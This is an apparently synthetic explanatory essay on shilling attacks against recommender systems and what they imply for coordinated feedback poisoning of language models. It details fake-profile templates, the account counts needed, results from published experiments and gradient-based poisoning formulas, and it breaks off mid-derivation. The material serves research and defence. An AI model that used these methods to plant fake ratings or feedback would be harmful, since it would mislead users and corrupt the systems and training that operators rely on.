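# Shilling attacks on recommender systems and what they suggest about coordinated steering of feedback-trained language models

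## How collaborative filtering works and what a shilling attack is

A recommender system is software that searches a catalogue too large for anyone to look through and picks out the films, books or products a particular person will probably like. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the ratings or behaviour of other users, so the system doesn't need descriptions of the items. If the people who agreed with Alice about twenty films also loved a twenty-first, the system recommends that film to her.

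A shilling attack exploits this dependence on other people. The attacker opens fake accounts, gives each one a plausible set of ratings, and has all of them rate a chosen item very high or very low. Some researchers prefer the term "profile injection", where a profile is all the ratings or interactions recorded under one account. An open recommender lets anyone add users and ratings, so the attacker does not need to break in. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, allow the attacker only to add new users and their ratings, and exclude password cracking, denial of service and bribery. The operator's problem is that attackers "cannot be readily distinguished from ordinary users" (*Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, 2007).

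Language models trained on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down on an answer, have the same weakness, because their operators also can't see the motives of the accounts giving feedback. Researchers have been attacking and defending recommenders in experiments since 2002, so it makes sense to look to their results for evidence of what a few coordinated accounts can do.

### The rating matrix and three ways to predict from it

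Ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where a cell holds a rating if that user rated that item. Most cells are empty. MovieLens 100K, a small public data set used in many shilling experiments, has 100,000 ratings from 1 to 5 by 943 users on 1,682 films, so about 94% of its table is blank. GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group that runs the MovieLens film site, collected the ratings between September 1997 and April 1998. It removed users with fewer than 20 ratings, so the data excludes casual visitors who rated only a few films.

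The system predicts the ratings missing from each user's row. It can then show Alice the predicted rating of a film she looks up, or list the films with the highest predicted ratings for her.

**User-based nearest neighbours.** This method compares rows. To predict user u's rating of item i, the system finds the k users most similar to u who have rated i, and combines their opinions:

p(u,i) = mean(u) + Σ sim(u,v) · (r(v,i) − mean(v)) / Σ |sim(u,v)|

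Here r(v,i) is neighbour v's rating of the item, mean(v) is v's average rating, and sim(u,v) is usually the Pearson correlation between the ratings of u and v on the items they share. Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for differences in how people rate, since some often give fives and others almost never do. Lam and Riedl used 20 neighbours and ignored anyone whose similarity was below 0.1.

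Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, gives a toy example. Alice has rated four books 5, 2, 3 and 3, an average of 3.25, and the system has to predict her rating of a book by Eve, the attacker. The closest to Alice of seven genuine users has a correlation of 0.94 with her, an average rating of 3, and a rating of 2 for Eve's book, one point below that average. With only one neighbour, the similarity cancels out of the formula, and Alice's predicted rating is 3.25 − 1 = 2.25. Eve then adds three fake profiles that all give her book a 5. One of them correlates perfectly with Alice and has an average of 3.75, so the prediction becomes 3.25 + 1.25 = 4.5. (Williams simplifies by copying the nearest neighbour's rating, which takes the prediction from 2 to 5.) Using three neighbours reduces the effect, but the prediction still rises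 from 2.5 to 3.9 because two of the three closest profiles now belong to Eve.

Alice's perfect correlation with the fake profile is based on only two books they have both rated, and a correlation over two items is nearly always exactly 1 or −1. Practical systems therefore reduce the similarity score of users who have rated few of the same items. Lam and Riedl's version scales it by n/50, where n is the number of shared items. A fake profile with only a handful of ratings then has almost no influence, so the attacker has to rate many items.

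**Item-based nearest neighbours.** Here the system compares columns. It looks for items that Alice has rated and whose ratings across all users resemble those of the item in question, then takes a weighted average of Alice's own ratings:

p(u,i) = Σ sim(i,j) · r(u,j) / Σ sim(i,j)

Suppose Alice gave a 5 to a film whose similarity to the target is 0.8 and a 2 to a film whose similarity is 0.2. Her predicted rating for the target is (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) / 1.0 = 4.4. Other people's ratings affect this prediction only through the similarities, and Eve cannot change Alice's ratings. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues point out in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that an attacker can write a whole user profile from scratch but can only add to an item's column, which also contains everyone else's ratings. Eve therefore has to add ratings that make her book's column look like the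 columns of books that Alice already likes.

**Matrix factorization.** Instead of looking up neighbours, this method gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, a vector, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two vectors together:

p(u,i) = x(u) · y(i)

Training chooses the vectors that come closest to the known ratings. A common version minimizes

Σ (r(u,i) − x(u) · y(i))² + λ (Σ |x(u)|² + Σ |y(i)|²)

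where the first sum runs over the filled cells only, and the term with λ keeps the numbers from growing large just to match a few odd ratings. One number in a film's vector might end up tracking how frightening the film is, and the matching number in a user's vector how much that user enjoys being frightened, although nobody labels them.

A fake rating affects this kind of model by moving the target item's vector. If the user vectors stay fixed, finding y(i) is an ordinary regression on the people who rated item i, and each fake rating adds a data point. The vector of an item with thousands of honest ratings will barely move, but that of an item with five can move a long way. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) uses this movement as a sign of false ratings.

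### What a fake profile contains

Researchers have settled on a standard anatomy. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) divides the catalogue, from the point of view of one fake profile, into four parts:

- The target item is the one whose recommendations the attacker wants to change.
- Selected items are a group that the attacker picks by hand to give the attack its character. They are the same in every fake profile.
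- Filler items are other items, usually random ones, that make the profile resemble a real user's. Each fake profile has its own.
- Unrated items are everything else.

A push attack promotes the target by having every fake profile give it the highest rating on the scale, while a nuke attack demotes it with the lowest. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, gives the example of Eve, who has written a fantasy book for children and would rather reach fans of Harry Potter than readers of gardening books. Her selected items could be the Harry Potter novels, all given the highest rating, and her filler items could be assorted unrelated titles.

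Filler and selected items help disguise a fake profile, and they also let it influence a user-based recommender. If the profile contained only a 5 for Eve's book, it would have no rated item in common with Alice, so it would have no similarity to her and would never become one of her neighbours.

Not every attack uses all four parts. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) lists several attacks with no selected items and allows an attack to have more than one target. Researchers devised the scheme for star-rating sites, but *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) still uses the division into target, selected and filler items, even though its fake users can post reviews as well as ratings.

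Filler size is the percentage of all items that a fake profile rates as filler. In MovieLens 100K, a filler size of 3% means about 50 films, roughly half the 106 that the average genuine user has rated. According to Williams, adding ratings to an account is easier than opening another account, but nobody has read every book or seen every film, so a profile that rates much of the catalogue is recognizably fake.

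An attacker might also want to make the recommendations so bad that customers leave, perhaps for a rival shop, rather than to push or nuke any particular item. Lam and Riedl raised this possibility but did not test it.

### Early studies and an early incident

Researchers studied organized lying on the internet before anyone applied the idea to collaborative filtering. Lam and Riedl cite work from 2000 by Dellarocas on unfair ratings in the reputation systems of trading sites such as eBay. *Promoting Recommendations* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002) presented an early attack on collaborative filtering itself. The three and Kushmerick then wrote a longer analysis of user-based recommenders, to which Burke and colleagues trace the terms "push" and "nuke". The attacker in that analysis was very well informed, with fake profiles that matched real ones in everything except the target. *Recommender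 Systems* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2005) reported that attacks could still succeed with little knowledge of the domain.

Lam and Riedl's 2004 study gave the shilling attack its name and established much of the field's experimental routine. They worked at GroupLens, which ran the MovieLens recommender, and were motivated partly by a long-standing MovieLens user who was convinced that people were shilling new films. They looked hard for signs of this and found none. In simulated attacks on 7,463 users' ratings, they found that a user-based recommender was far easier to manipulate than an item-based one.

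At least one odd case had already occurred outside the laboratory. In December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the Christian broadcaster Pat Robertson, listed a gay sex manual among the items that the same customers had also shopped for. According to Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out*, Amazon removed the link, and its spokeswoman said an investigation had ruled out the possibility that hundreds of customers had gone to both items. The magazine concluded that someone had tampered with the recommendations, and reported that pranksters had since moved on to another recommendation feature on the same page.

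This is thin evidence. Amazon did not identify a culprit or say how many accounts were involved in its statement, and the motive was evidently mockery rather than profit. But the list was based on what visitors shopped for rather than their star ratings, so the case suggests that a recommender that uses no ratings is vulnerable to the same trick.

### Measuring what an attack achieves

Two measures turn up in nearly every experiment. Prediction shift is the average change in the target item's predicted rating. If p(u,i) is the prediction before the attack and p′(u,i) the prediction after it, then for a set U of test users

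prediction shift(i) = Σ (p′(u,i) − p(u,i)) / |U|

and experimenters average the result over many target items, since one film may be much easier to move than another. Mobasher and colleagues, for instance, used 50 films and about 50 test users. The sign needs some care. In their formula a positive number always means a higher predicted rating, so a successful nuke attack has a negative shift. Lam and Riedl count movement in the direction the attacker wanted, which makes a successful nuke positive.

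Hit ratio is the share of users whose top-N list contains the target item. Let H(u,i) be 1 if item i is among the N items that the system recommends to user u, and 0 if it is not. Then

hit ratio(i) = Σ H(u,i) / |U|

If the target appears in the lists of 10 out of 50 test users, the hit ratio is 0.2. That number means little without the hit ratio before the attack. It also depends on N, the length of the list, because getting into a list of 40 is easier than getting into a list of 10. Lam and Riedl chose 40 for a closely related measure after finding that half of the 137,991 MovieLens searches they examined ended within the first 40 films.

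For an attacker who wants sales, hit ratio matters more than prediction shift because users mostly see lists. Raising a film's predicted rating from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale will probably change nothing, since films with a prediction of 3 rarely make anyone's list. Raising another film's prediction from 4 to 5 is the same one-point shift, but it may put the film at the top. Mobasher and colleagues add that an attack can also alter the scores of other items, so the target's score may rise and still not overtake its competitors'.

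### What "a 1% attack" means

Attack size usually means the number of fake profiles as a percentage of the genuine ones, as in *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*. Mobasher and colleagues instead use a percentage of all profiles in the system, and Williams uses a plain count. The two percentages differ little for small attacks. For MovieLens 100K, 1% is between nine and ten fake profiles under either definition. At 15%, the largest size in Mobasher and colleagues' experiments, the first definition gives about 141 fake profiles and the second about 166.

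An attack's share of the profiles is easily confused with its share of the ratings. In a 1% attack on MovieLens 100K with a filler size of 3%, nine fake profiles each rate the target and about 50 filler films. Together they add about 460 ratings to the existing 100,000, so the attack makes up 1% of the accounts but less than half a percent of the ratings.

By contrast, each fake user in Lam and Riedl's attack rated all 3,404 films in the data set, so a tiny share of the accounts supplied a large share of the ratings.

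| Attack | Fake profiles | As a share of genuine profiles | Fake ratings | As a share of genuine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, 1% attack, 3% filler | 9 | 1.0% | about 460 | 0.46% |
| Lam and Riedl, smallest attack | 25 | 0.3% | about 85,000 | 8.5% |
| Lam and Riedl, largest attack | 100 | 1.3% | about 340,000 | 34% |

The first and last rows are nearly the same size when measured by accounts, but they differ by a factor of more than 70 when measured by ratings. A report that "about 1%" of fake data was enough to shift a recommender is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear whether the percentage refers to accounts or ratings.

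Neither percentage measures the fake ratings' share of the target's own ratings. The average film in MovieLens 100K has about 59 ratings, so nine fake ones would make up roughly 13% of its new total. Lam and Riedl attacked one film with 7 ratings and another with 2,654. Adding 25 fake ratings would make them 78% of the first film's total and less than 1% of the second's. An attack that is small relative to the whole system can therefore supply most of one item's ratings, especially if the item is new and starts with none, and new items are the ones sellers most want to promote.

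One person could set up nine accounts in an evening, but 1% of a service with 100 million users is a million accounts. It isn't obvious whether the count or the percentage should carry over from a small data set to a large service. In a recommender with 20 neighbours, the fake profiles have to be closer to Alice than her closest genuine matches are, and a larger population will contain more people who are very close to her. That suggests that nine accounts would have less effect on a larger site, but not that the attacker would need a full 1%. The number of accounts also determines much of the cost of the attack. Williams assumes that a capable attacker will automate the ratings, so the site owner's best chance to add to that cost is at registration, by requiring a step that needs a human for every new account.

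## Fake profiles built from simple templates, and how few were needed

Every fake account takes some effort, so attackers want each one to have as much effect as possible. Mobasher and colleagues divide that effort into knowledge, what the attacker must find out about the system and its users, and execution, the work of entering profiles and ratings. Much of the early research on shilling looked for templates, or simple rules for filling in a profile, that required little of either. The table gives six well-known templates for a rating scale of 1 to 5.

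| Template | Target item | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 to push, 1 to nuke | None | Random items, rated around the average of all ratings in the system | One overall average |
| Average | 5 to push, 1 to nuke | None | Random items, each rated around its own average | The average rating of each filler item |
| Bandwagon | 5 to push, 1 to nuke | A few bestsellers, rated 5 | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
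| Segment | 5 | A few favourites of the intended audience, rated 5 | Random items, rated 1 | What that audience likes |
| Love/hate | 1 | None | Random items, rated 5 | Nothing |
| Reverse bandwagon | 1 | Well-known items that most people dislike, rated 1 | As in the random attack | Which items flopped |

### How a template gets a profile into the neighbourhood

In a user-based recommender, a fake profile affects the predictions for Alice only if it becomes one of her nearest neighbours, which requires its ratings to correlate with hers. In Lam and Riedl's version of the random attack, each filler rating comes from a bell curve with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which roughly matches the ratings in their database. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about individual films. But the filler ratings are also unrelated to which films are good, so their expected correlation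 with Alice's ratings is zero. Some profiles will still match her taste by chance, and the recommender will select those because it looks for the best matches.

The average attack exploits the broad agreement in people's ratings. Alice probably rates widely admired films above widely disliked ones, so a profile that gives each film its average rating will correlate at least mildly with hers, and with almost everyone else's. In principle the attacker has to look up the average rating of every filler item, but this is often easy. MovieLens showed its users these averages and, as Lam and Riedl point out, so does the Internet Movie Database.

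An attacker can choose the popular items for a bandwagon attack from a bestseller list. A few titles receive a large share of all ratings, so a profile that includes one of them overlaps with many users. Mobasher and colleagues give the example of Eve pairing her book with *The Da Vinci Code*. The random filler ratings make the fake profiles differ from one another, so at least some are more likely to correlate with any given user.

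Once the fake profiles are in the neighbourhood, the arithmetic is simple. Take a user whose average rating is 3.6 and who has 20 equally similar neighbours, all of whom rated the target half a point below their own averages. The prediction is 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1. Now suppose that five fake profiles displace five of those neighbours, and that each rates the target 2 points above its own average:

prediction = 3.6 + (15 × (−0.5) + 5 × 2) / 20 = 3.6 + 0.125 = 3.725

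Each displaced neighbour adds 2.5/20, or 0.125, to the prediction. Nine of them, about as many accounts as a 1% attack on MovieLens 100K, would bring it to 4.225, and sixteen would take it past the top of the scale. Beyond 20 accounts the attacker gains little, because the neighbourhood has no more places to fill. (Extra accounts still help a bit, since the recommender can choose the best matches from a larger supply.)

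The fake profile's own average matters too, because the formula subtracts it. A 5 from a profile that averages 3.6 counts as +1.4, while a 5 from a profile that averages 1.5 counts as +3.5. The popular attack, a variant of the bandwagon attack that requires more information, exploits this by rating only well-known items, giving a 2 to the better-liked ones and a 1 to the others. The profile still correlates with ordinary taste, but its average is very low.

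On MovieLens 100K, with profiles of 100 items, a 2% popular attack put the target in the top-ten lists of 65% of users, compared with 3% for an average attack of the same size that used the 100 most-rated films. The probe attack reached 34%. In this attack, the attacker opens an account, rates a few items, and copies the recommender's own predictions into the fake profiles, so the recommender supplies most of the knowledge the attacker lacks. The popular attack requires the attacker to guess which well-known items people prefer, but O'Mahony and colleagues found that a partly informed guess is enough.

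### The experiments on user-based recommenders

*Collaborative Recommendation: A Robustness Analysis* (2004), by O'Mahony, Hurley, Kushmerick and Silvestre, considered a well-informed attacker who copies whole profiles of real users from the database and adds a rating for the target. Mobasher and colleagues call this a sampling attack. A copied profile has the same correlation with Alice as the original does. The paper analysed in theory how noise affects the predictions and ran experiments on real data. It measured how many of the target's predictions stayed within a set distance of their old values, and how far the predictions moved on average towards the attacker's goal. The attacks succeeded at both pushing and nuking, which established that the algorithm was unstable, though hardly any outsider would have the database to copy from.

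Lam and Riedl therefore limited their attacker to broad statistics and public information. They ran 24 experiments, covering every combination of two algorithms, two templates (random and average), push or nuke, and 25, 50 or 100 fake users. The 22 target films included one with no ratings. The table shows the push results for the smallest and largest attacks. Its last two columns convert the published percentage increases into the number of target films in an average user's top 40.

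| Template | Fake users | Prediction shift, user-based | Prediction shift, item-based | Targets in top 40, user-based | Targets in top 40, item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | – | – | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Random | 25 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 4.6 | 0.60 |
| Random | 100 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| Average | 25 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 7.9 | 0.62 |
| Average | 100 | 1.30 | 0.47 | 11.5 | 0.52 |

With the average template, 25 fake users (a third of 1% of the user base) raised user-based predictions by one point, and the target films took up about a fifth of everyone's top 40. Four times as many fake users added only another 0.27 of a point, as expected if the first 25 had already filled most of the 20 places.

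An internal reviewer of Lam and Riedl's paper suspected that the attacks worked because the neighbourhood was small, since 25 fake users can easily crowd out 20 neighbours but not 500. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours. The results hardly changed, and the larger neighbourhood was if anything easier to attack. They don't explain this, but their list of targets suggests a reason. Only people who have rated a film can be neighbours for predicting it, and 18 of the 22 films had fewer than 500 ratings, so most of these films didn't have 500 honest neighbours to outweigh the fake ones. The algorithm also reduces the similarity between users who have rated few films in common, but the fake users avoided this because they had rated every film.

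*Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) tested much shorter profiles on MovieLens 100K. Against a user-based recommender, the average attack worked best with a filler size of 3%, the random attack with 6%, and the bandwagon attack with 3% and a single bestseller. The average attack produced the largest prediction shift, enough to move a film from the overall average of 3.6 to the top of the scale. The bandwagon attack came close, and at an attack size of 10% it had the highest hit ratio of the three. Public information about which films were popular was therefore about as useful to an attacker as the exact average rating of every film.

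A profile with 50 ratings can do as well as one with hundreds, probably because correlations over a few items are erratic. A profile that rates a random 3% of the films shares about three with the average MovieLens 100K user (50 × 106 / 1,682), and a correlation of 0.9 over three films is not unusual. A profile that shares 60 films with Alice will show the moderate correlation that average taste has with hers. Short profiles therefore give the attacker more extreme correlations, and the nearest-neighbour rule keeps only the high ones.

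This works only if the recommender does not discount those correlations for resting on few shared ratings. The user-based algorithm that Mobasher and colleagues describe has no such discount. Lam and Riedl's n/50 scaling would cut even a perfect correlation over three shared films to 0.06, below the cutoff of 0.1 that both groups used, which is why the fake users in Lam and Riedl's study rated everything. So the finding that a small attack works with 3% filler applies to recommenders without the discount. Against a recommender with it, an attacker would have to enter far more ratings or choose items that most people have rated.

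The comparisons in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* also favour the attacker. For each combination of template and algorithm, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues chose the filler size that gave the largest prediction shift. Their results are useful to a defender as estimates of the damage a well-tuned attack can do. But they overstate what a typical attacker would achieve at the first attempt, because a real attacker can't run the attack at every filler size and keep the best result.

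### Why the item-based method resisted, and whom the segment attack reached

Lam and Riedl's table shows that the item-based recommender changed much less. A fake profile can help the target item in that system only by making it look similar to something Alice already likes, and the average attack isn't designed to do that.

Both research groups measured similarity with the adjusted cosine. For each user who rated both items, it multiplies the two ratings' differences from that user's average, then adds up the products and scales the total to lie between −1 and 1. A fake profile from an average attack rates the target about 1.4 above its own average and a well-liked filler film perhaps 0.6 above, which adds 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 to the pair's total before scaling. With a disliked filler film, the product is negative. The contributions are also scattered, because with a filler size of 3%, any particular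 film has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in at least one of nine fake profiles. Lam and Riedl's fake users rated every film, yet their average attack still moved item-based predictions by less than half a point.

A segment profile is designed to make the target more similar to a few chosen items. Suppose it gives a 5 to the target and to three horror films, and a 1 to 50 random fillers. Its average rating is 1.3, so the target and the horror films are each 3.7 above average. The profile therefore adds 3.7 × 3.7, or nearly 14, to each pairing of the target with a horror film. That is about sixteen times as much as in the average attack, and every fake profile adds to the same three pairings. The fillers are slightly below the profile's average, so the target becomes a little less similar to everything else.

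If Alice gave those three films a 5, a 4 and a 5, and they become the target's closest matches, her predicted rating for the target will be about 4.7. A viewer who gave all three a 2 will get a prediction near 2. The attack therefore does little to promote the film to people who dislike horror. This probably suits the attacker, since those people wouldn't have bought the film and might have complained about the recommendation.

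Mobasher and colleagues derived this template from an impractical one, the favorite item attack, in which the attacker knows which items one particular person likes and builds profiles just for that person. That attack worked against both kinds of recommender, but an attacker is unlikely to have that information or to want a separate attack for each customer. The favourites of horror fans as a group are easy to find, and the researchers took *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds* from public lists. They defined the audience as users who had given a 4 or 5 to any three of these five films, and tested 50 of these users at a time. A second segment, defined by Harrison Ford's films, gave similar results.

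In the same study, average and bandwagon attacks moved item-based predictions by no more than about 0.6 of a point, even at an attack size of 15%. According to Williams and colleagues, a segment attack of 1%, or ten fake profiles, shifted predictions for horror fans by 0.6, but its effect across all users was unremarkable. Anyone who judged the attack by its average prediction shift would therefore miss most of its effect on the fans.

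The experimenters made targeting easy because they defined the audience by the same films that the fake profiles rated 5. To test how much this mattered, they loosened the definition to users who liked any two of the five films, and then any one. The effect weakened as the audience became less specialized, but it remained strong for users who liked only two of the films. An attacker with a rough idea of the audience's taste would probably still reach much of that audience.

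The segment attack also works on user-based recommenders, where Williams and colleagues found a larger shift among horror fans than in the item-based system. Choosing an item-based recommender reduces the damage and rules out the attacker's easiest options, but a small group of accounts can still reach a chosen audience. Much the same is true of matrix factorization, where fake users can promote a target item within one cluster of users by rating it highly and otherwise imitating that cluster's ratings. This doesn't require detailed knowledge of the system.

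### Demotion works differently

Different templates work best for promoting an item and for demoting one. In the demotion experiments in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, the love/hate attack, which requires no knowledge of the system, shifted user-based predictions the most, almost twice as much as the average attack did.

The profile's own average again explains part of the difference. With 50 fillers rated 5 and the target rated 1, a love/hate profile averages 4.9, so its rating of the target counts as −3.9. A rating of 1 in an average-attack profile counts as roughly −2.5.

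A profile that rates every film 5 except the target can still correlate with real users. The target's 1 lowers the profile's average to slightly below 5, so every filler rating is slightly above average. Correlation depends on the pattern of these deviations, regardless of their size. The profile therefore correlates positively with any user who, on the whole, rated the shared films above their own average, and random selection will produce many such users.

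At an attack size of 10%, a reversed profile, with fillers at 1 and the target at 5, raised predictions by only slightly more than one point, less than the random attack did. By the same reasoning, it should have been a powerful push attack, and the asymmetry surprised the researchers. They point to the scarcity of low ratings in MovieLens, which gives each low rating more effect. Predictions also have more room to fall than to rise, since a film predicted at 3.6 can fall by 2.6 points but rise by only 1.4.

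Against the item-based recommender, love/hate and random nuke attacks failed completely. Lam and Riedl had already seen a similar result, which suggests that an attacker who picks the wrong template can promote the item they meant to demote. Their random nuke attack slightly raised the target's item-based predictions, and with 100 fake users the target films appeared in top-40 lists more than four times as often as before. They weren't sure why, but they showed in small examples that an attack that lowers an item for some users may raise it for others.

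The reverse bandwagon attack was designed for this case. The experimenters took the 25 films with the lowest average ratings among those rated by at least ten people, and had the fake profiles give these films and the target a 1. This makes the target's ratings resemble those of the flops, so the system predicts that anyone who disliked the flops will dislike the target too. On the item-based system, the attack did nearly as well as the average attack, which was the strongest nuke attack, and the attacker only needed to know some notorious flops.

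Demotion is also easier than the prediction shifts suggest, because most items have little visibility to lose. In MovieLens, an average film appears in fewer than 10% of users' lists even when the lists have 50 places. Lam and Riedl's 100 average-template accounts cut the target films' appearances by 75% in the user-based system and 71% in the item-based one. But the item-based lists had contained only 0.24 of the 22 films before the attack, so an ordinary user probably wouldn't have noticed.

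### Profiles that imitate influential users

All these templates imitate either an average user or a fan. Some real users have much more influence than others because they turn up in many other people's neighbourhoods. David Wilson and Carlos Seminario studied what an attacker could do with that influence. In their first experiments, they took real influential users, whom they called power users, and changed only their ratings of the target. This measured how much influence such users have, but an attacker can't recruit them at will. Seminario then built synthetic profiles from the statistical characteristics of the real power users in *Evaluating Accuracy and Robustness Impacts of Power User Attacks* (2015).

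An attacker could choose whom to imitate in three ways: by picking the users who appear in the most neighbourhoods, those with the highest total similarity to everyone else, or those with the most ratings. Imitating the first or last group gave stronger attacks than imitating users with high total similarity. Counting ratings is by far the simplest method, and Seminario recommends it as the most efficient choice for an attacker. The selection methods also identified a significant percentage of the synthetic profiles as power users.

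Power users making up 5% or less of the user base significantly affected predictions and top-N lists in user-based, item-based and matrix factorization recommenders, for both films and music. Item-based systems were again harder to attack, but they were vulnerable to a variant that uses influential items instead of influential users and promotes several targets at once.

These results weaken the idea that an attacker has to choose between short, easily made profiles and conspicuous ones. A profile with a great many ratings looks odd next to an average user's, but real enthusiasts, or power users, also rate a great deal, and the system often relies on their ratings most. A site therefore can't remove everyone who looks like a power user without losing valuable data. Seminario found that removing power users harmed the recommendations more than reducing their influence did.

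### How far "a few percent" can be trusted

The claim that a few percent of fake profiles is enough to steer a recommender is correct for the experiments it comes from. It holds best for user-based nearest neighbours. Nearest-neighbour methods were in commercial use, and Van Roy and Yan list Amazon, Netflix and YouTube among the companies that used them. But the percentage depends on several conditions that are easy to leave out when repeating the claim.

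One is how many ratings the target has. In Lam and Riedl's strongest user-based push attack, the number of ratings explained 87% of the variation in how much the target films' presence in top-40 lists grew, with obscure films gaining the most. They gained more even though most of them had lower average ratings than the popular ones. The neighbour example shows why. Suppose only seven honest people have rated the target, again half a point below their averages. Thirteen fake profiles can take the empty places without displacing anybody, and the prediction becomes

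3.6 + (7 × (−0.5) + 13 × 2) / 20 = 4.725

For a film with thousands of ratings, the same 13 profiles would first have to correlate with the user more strongly than many honest neighbours do.

However, the number of ratings didn't predict the change in lists for the item-based system, and it was a poor guide to prediction shift. How much users liked a film correlated with its prediction shift in both systems, but not with its gain in the lists. Lam and Riedl had also expected films that divided opinion to be easier to manipulate, but found no evidence of this.

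A percentage of the user base is a poor guide to how many accounts an attacker needs to target a new item, because a new item starts with no ratings however large the service is. If the service will recommend an item after a handful of ratings, a handful of accounts may be enough to determine its first recommendations. If it waits for a hundred ratings, the attacker needs closer to a hundred accounts, or has to hope that honest users don't rate the item first.

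The density of the data, meaning the share of the rating table that is filled, can help or hurt the attacker, depending on the template. MovieLens 100K is very dense compared with a large shop's data, and so is Lam and Riedl's data set, which has 3.9% of its cells filled. If a shop sells 100,000 products and a customer has rated 100 of them, a fake profile with 50 random fillers would share 0.05 products with that customer on average. About 95% of the time it would have no overlap and could not become a neighbour. Keeping the filler size at 3% would mean rating 3,000 products per account. The random and average templates, which worked on MovieLens with 50 ratings, would be nearly useless there, while a bandwagon or segment attack could still overlap with customers' ratings through bestsellers. Sparse data also leaves honest users with fewer good neighbours to compete with the fake ones.

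Results also depend on the metric. The random push attack on the item-based system shifted predictions by only 0.03 to 0.07 of a point, yet it increased the targets' appearances in top-40 lists by 150% to 229%. The absolute increase was small: lists held a mean of 0.24 of the 22 target films before the attack and at most 0.79 after it. By contrast, the average attack on a user-based system produced prediction shifts among the largest in the literature, but the 2% version with popular fillers reached only 3% of top-ten lists.

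Most of the evidence also comes from film ratings on one research group's site. The doctoral thesis *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* proposes a framework for relating a recommender's robustness to the characteristics of its data. This is the right approach, because one percentage can't describe every system.

Seminario's experiments are the best check here on larger data. They included MovieLens sets with one million and ten million ratings, as well as Yahoo! Music, and attacks using a small share of the users remained effective. But in a larger set, a small share can mean many accounts. The set with ten million ratings has about 70,000 users, so 5% would be about 3,500 accounts, each imitating a user who rates many items. Creating them would take an organization, or at least someone with good software. Seminario calls for tests on production-sized data, with millions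 of users and items, before anyone generalizes the results, and notes that the attack models come from the laboratory because researchers hadn't been able to study attacks on live systems.

Laboratory experiments may also understate an attack's effects, because their simulated honest users never react to the altered recommendations. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which real people saw manipulated predictions and then tended to rate films closer to them. Some of those people may only have been conforming in what they reported, but the recommender learns from their ratings either way. A few fake profiles could therefore lead honest users to reinforce the attack without knowing it. Honest users could also counteract the attack, if people who buy a bad book because of a false recommendation then give it a 1.

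## Fake profiles computed by optimization

A template stays the same for every recommender, but attackers who know how a particular recommender learns can tailor fake profiles to it. They can train a copy of it on their own computer, test fake ratings on the copy, and keep the ones that put the target item in the most recommendation lists. Each test requires only computing time. Papers usually call this kind of attack data poisoning, a term that covers any attack, including shilling, that changes a model's behaviour by adding or altering training data.

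### One optimization inside another

Fake ratings take effect only once the operator has trained the recommender on them. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, therefore write the attacker's task as an optimization with two levels. Let R be the real ratings, F the fake ones, and θ the recommender's parameters, such as the user and item vectors in matrix factorization. The attacker looks for the F that minimizes

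A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimizes T(R, θ) + T(F, θ)

Here T is the recommender's ordinary training error, and A is a loss that shrinks as the target ranks higher in real users' lists. The operator solves the inner problem without knowing that some of the data is fake. The attacker has to predict how that solution will change with F.

Trying every F is infeasible. Even if nine fake profiles on MovieLens 100K recorded only whether each fake user had watched each of the 1,682 films, there would be 2^15,138 combinations, and each would need its own training run. Researchers use gradient descent instead. They start with some fake ratings, calculate how a small change in each would affect A, adjust each rating slightly in the direction that improves A, and repeat.

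Ratings are whole numbers, which rules out small changes, so the attacker allows fractions during the search and rounds them at the end. The hit ratio is awkward too, because it doesn't move at all until the target overtakes the last item in somebody's list. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, replace it with a smooth penalty for each item i in a user's list:

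1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(t)) / b))

where s(i) is the item's score, s(t) is the target's, and b is 0.01. If the target trails by 0.02 the penalty is 0.88, and if it leads by 0.02 the penalty is 0.12. Closing part of a gap therefore counts for something.

The hardest part is predicting how training will respond. By the chain rule, the gradient has two terms:

dA/dF = ∂A/∂F + (∂A/∂θ*) · (dθ*/dF)

The first term is the direct effect of the fake ratings on the predictions for real users. In most vector-based models it is zero, because the system predicts Alice's rating from her vector and the film's vector and doesn't use Eve's ratings again. Eve therefore influences these predictions only through the second term, the effect of her ratings on the trained parameters.

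Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, found a shortcut for matrix factorization. When training ends, each item's vector satisfies an equation that balances the errors on all of that item's ratings. The equation must still hold after a fake rating changes slightly, so the attacker can solve it for the movement of the vector without training again. For a fake user with vector z who gives item i the rating f(i),

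∂y(i)/∂f(i) = (λI + Σ x(u) x(u)ᵀ)⁻¹ z

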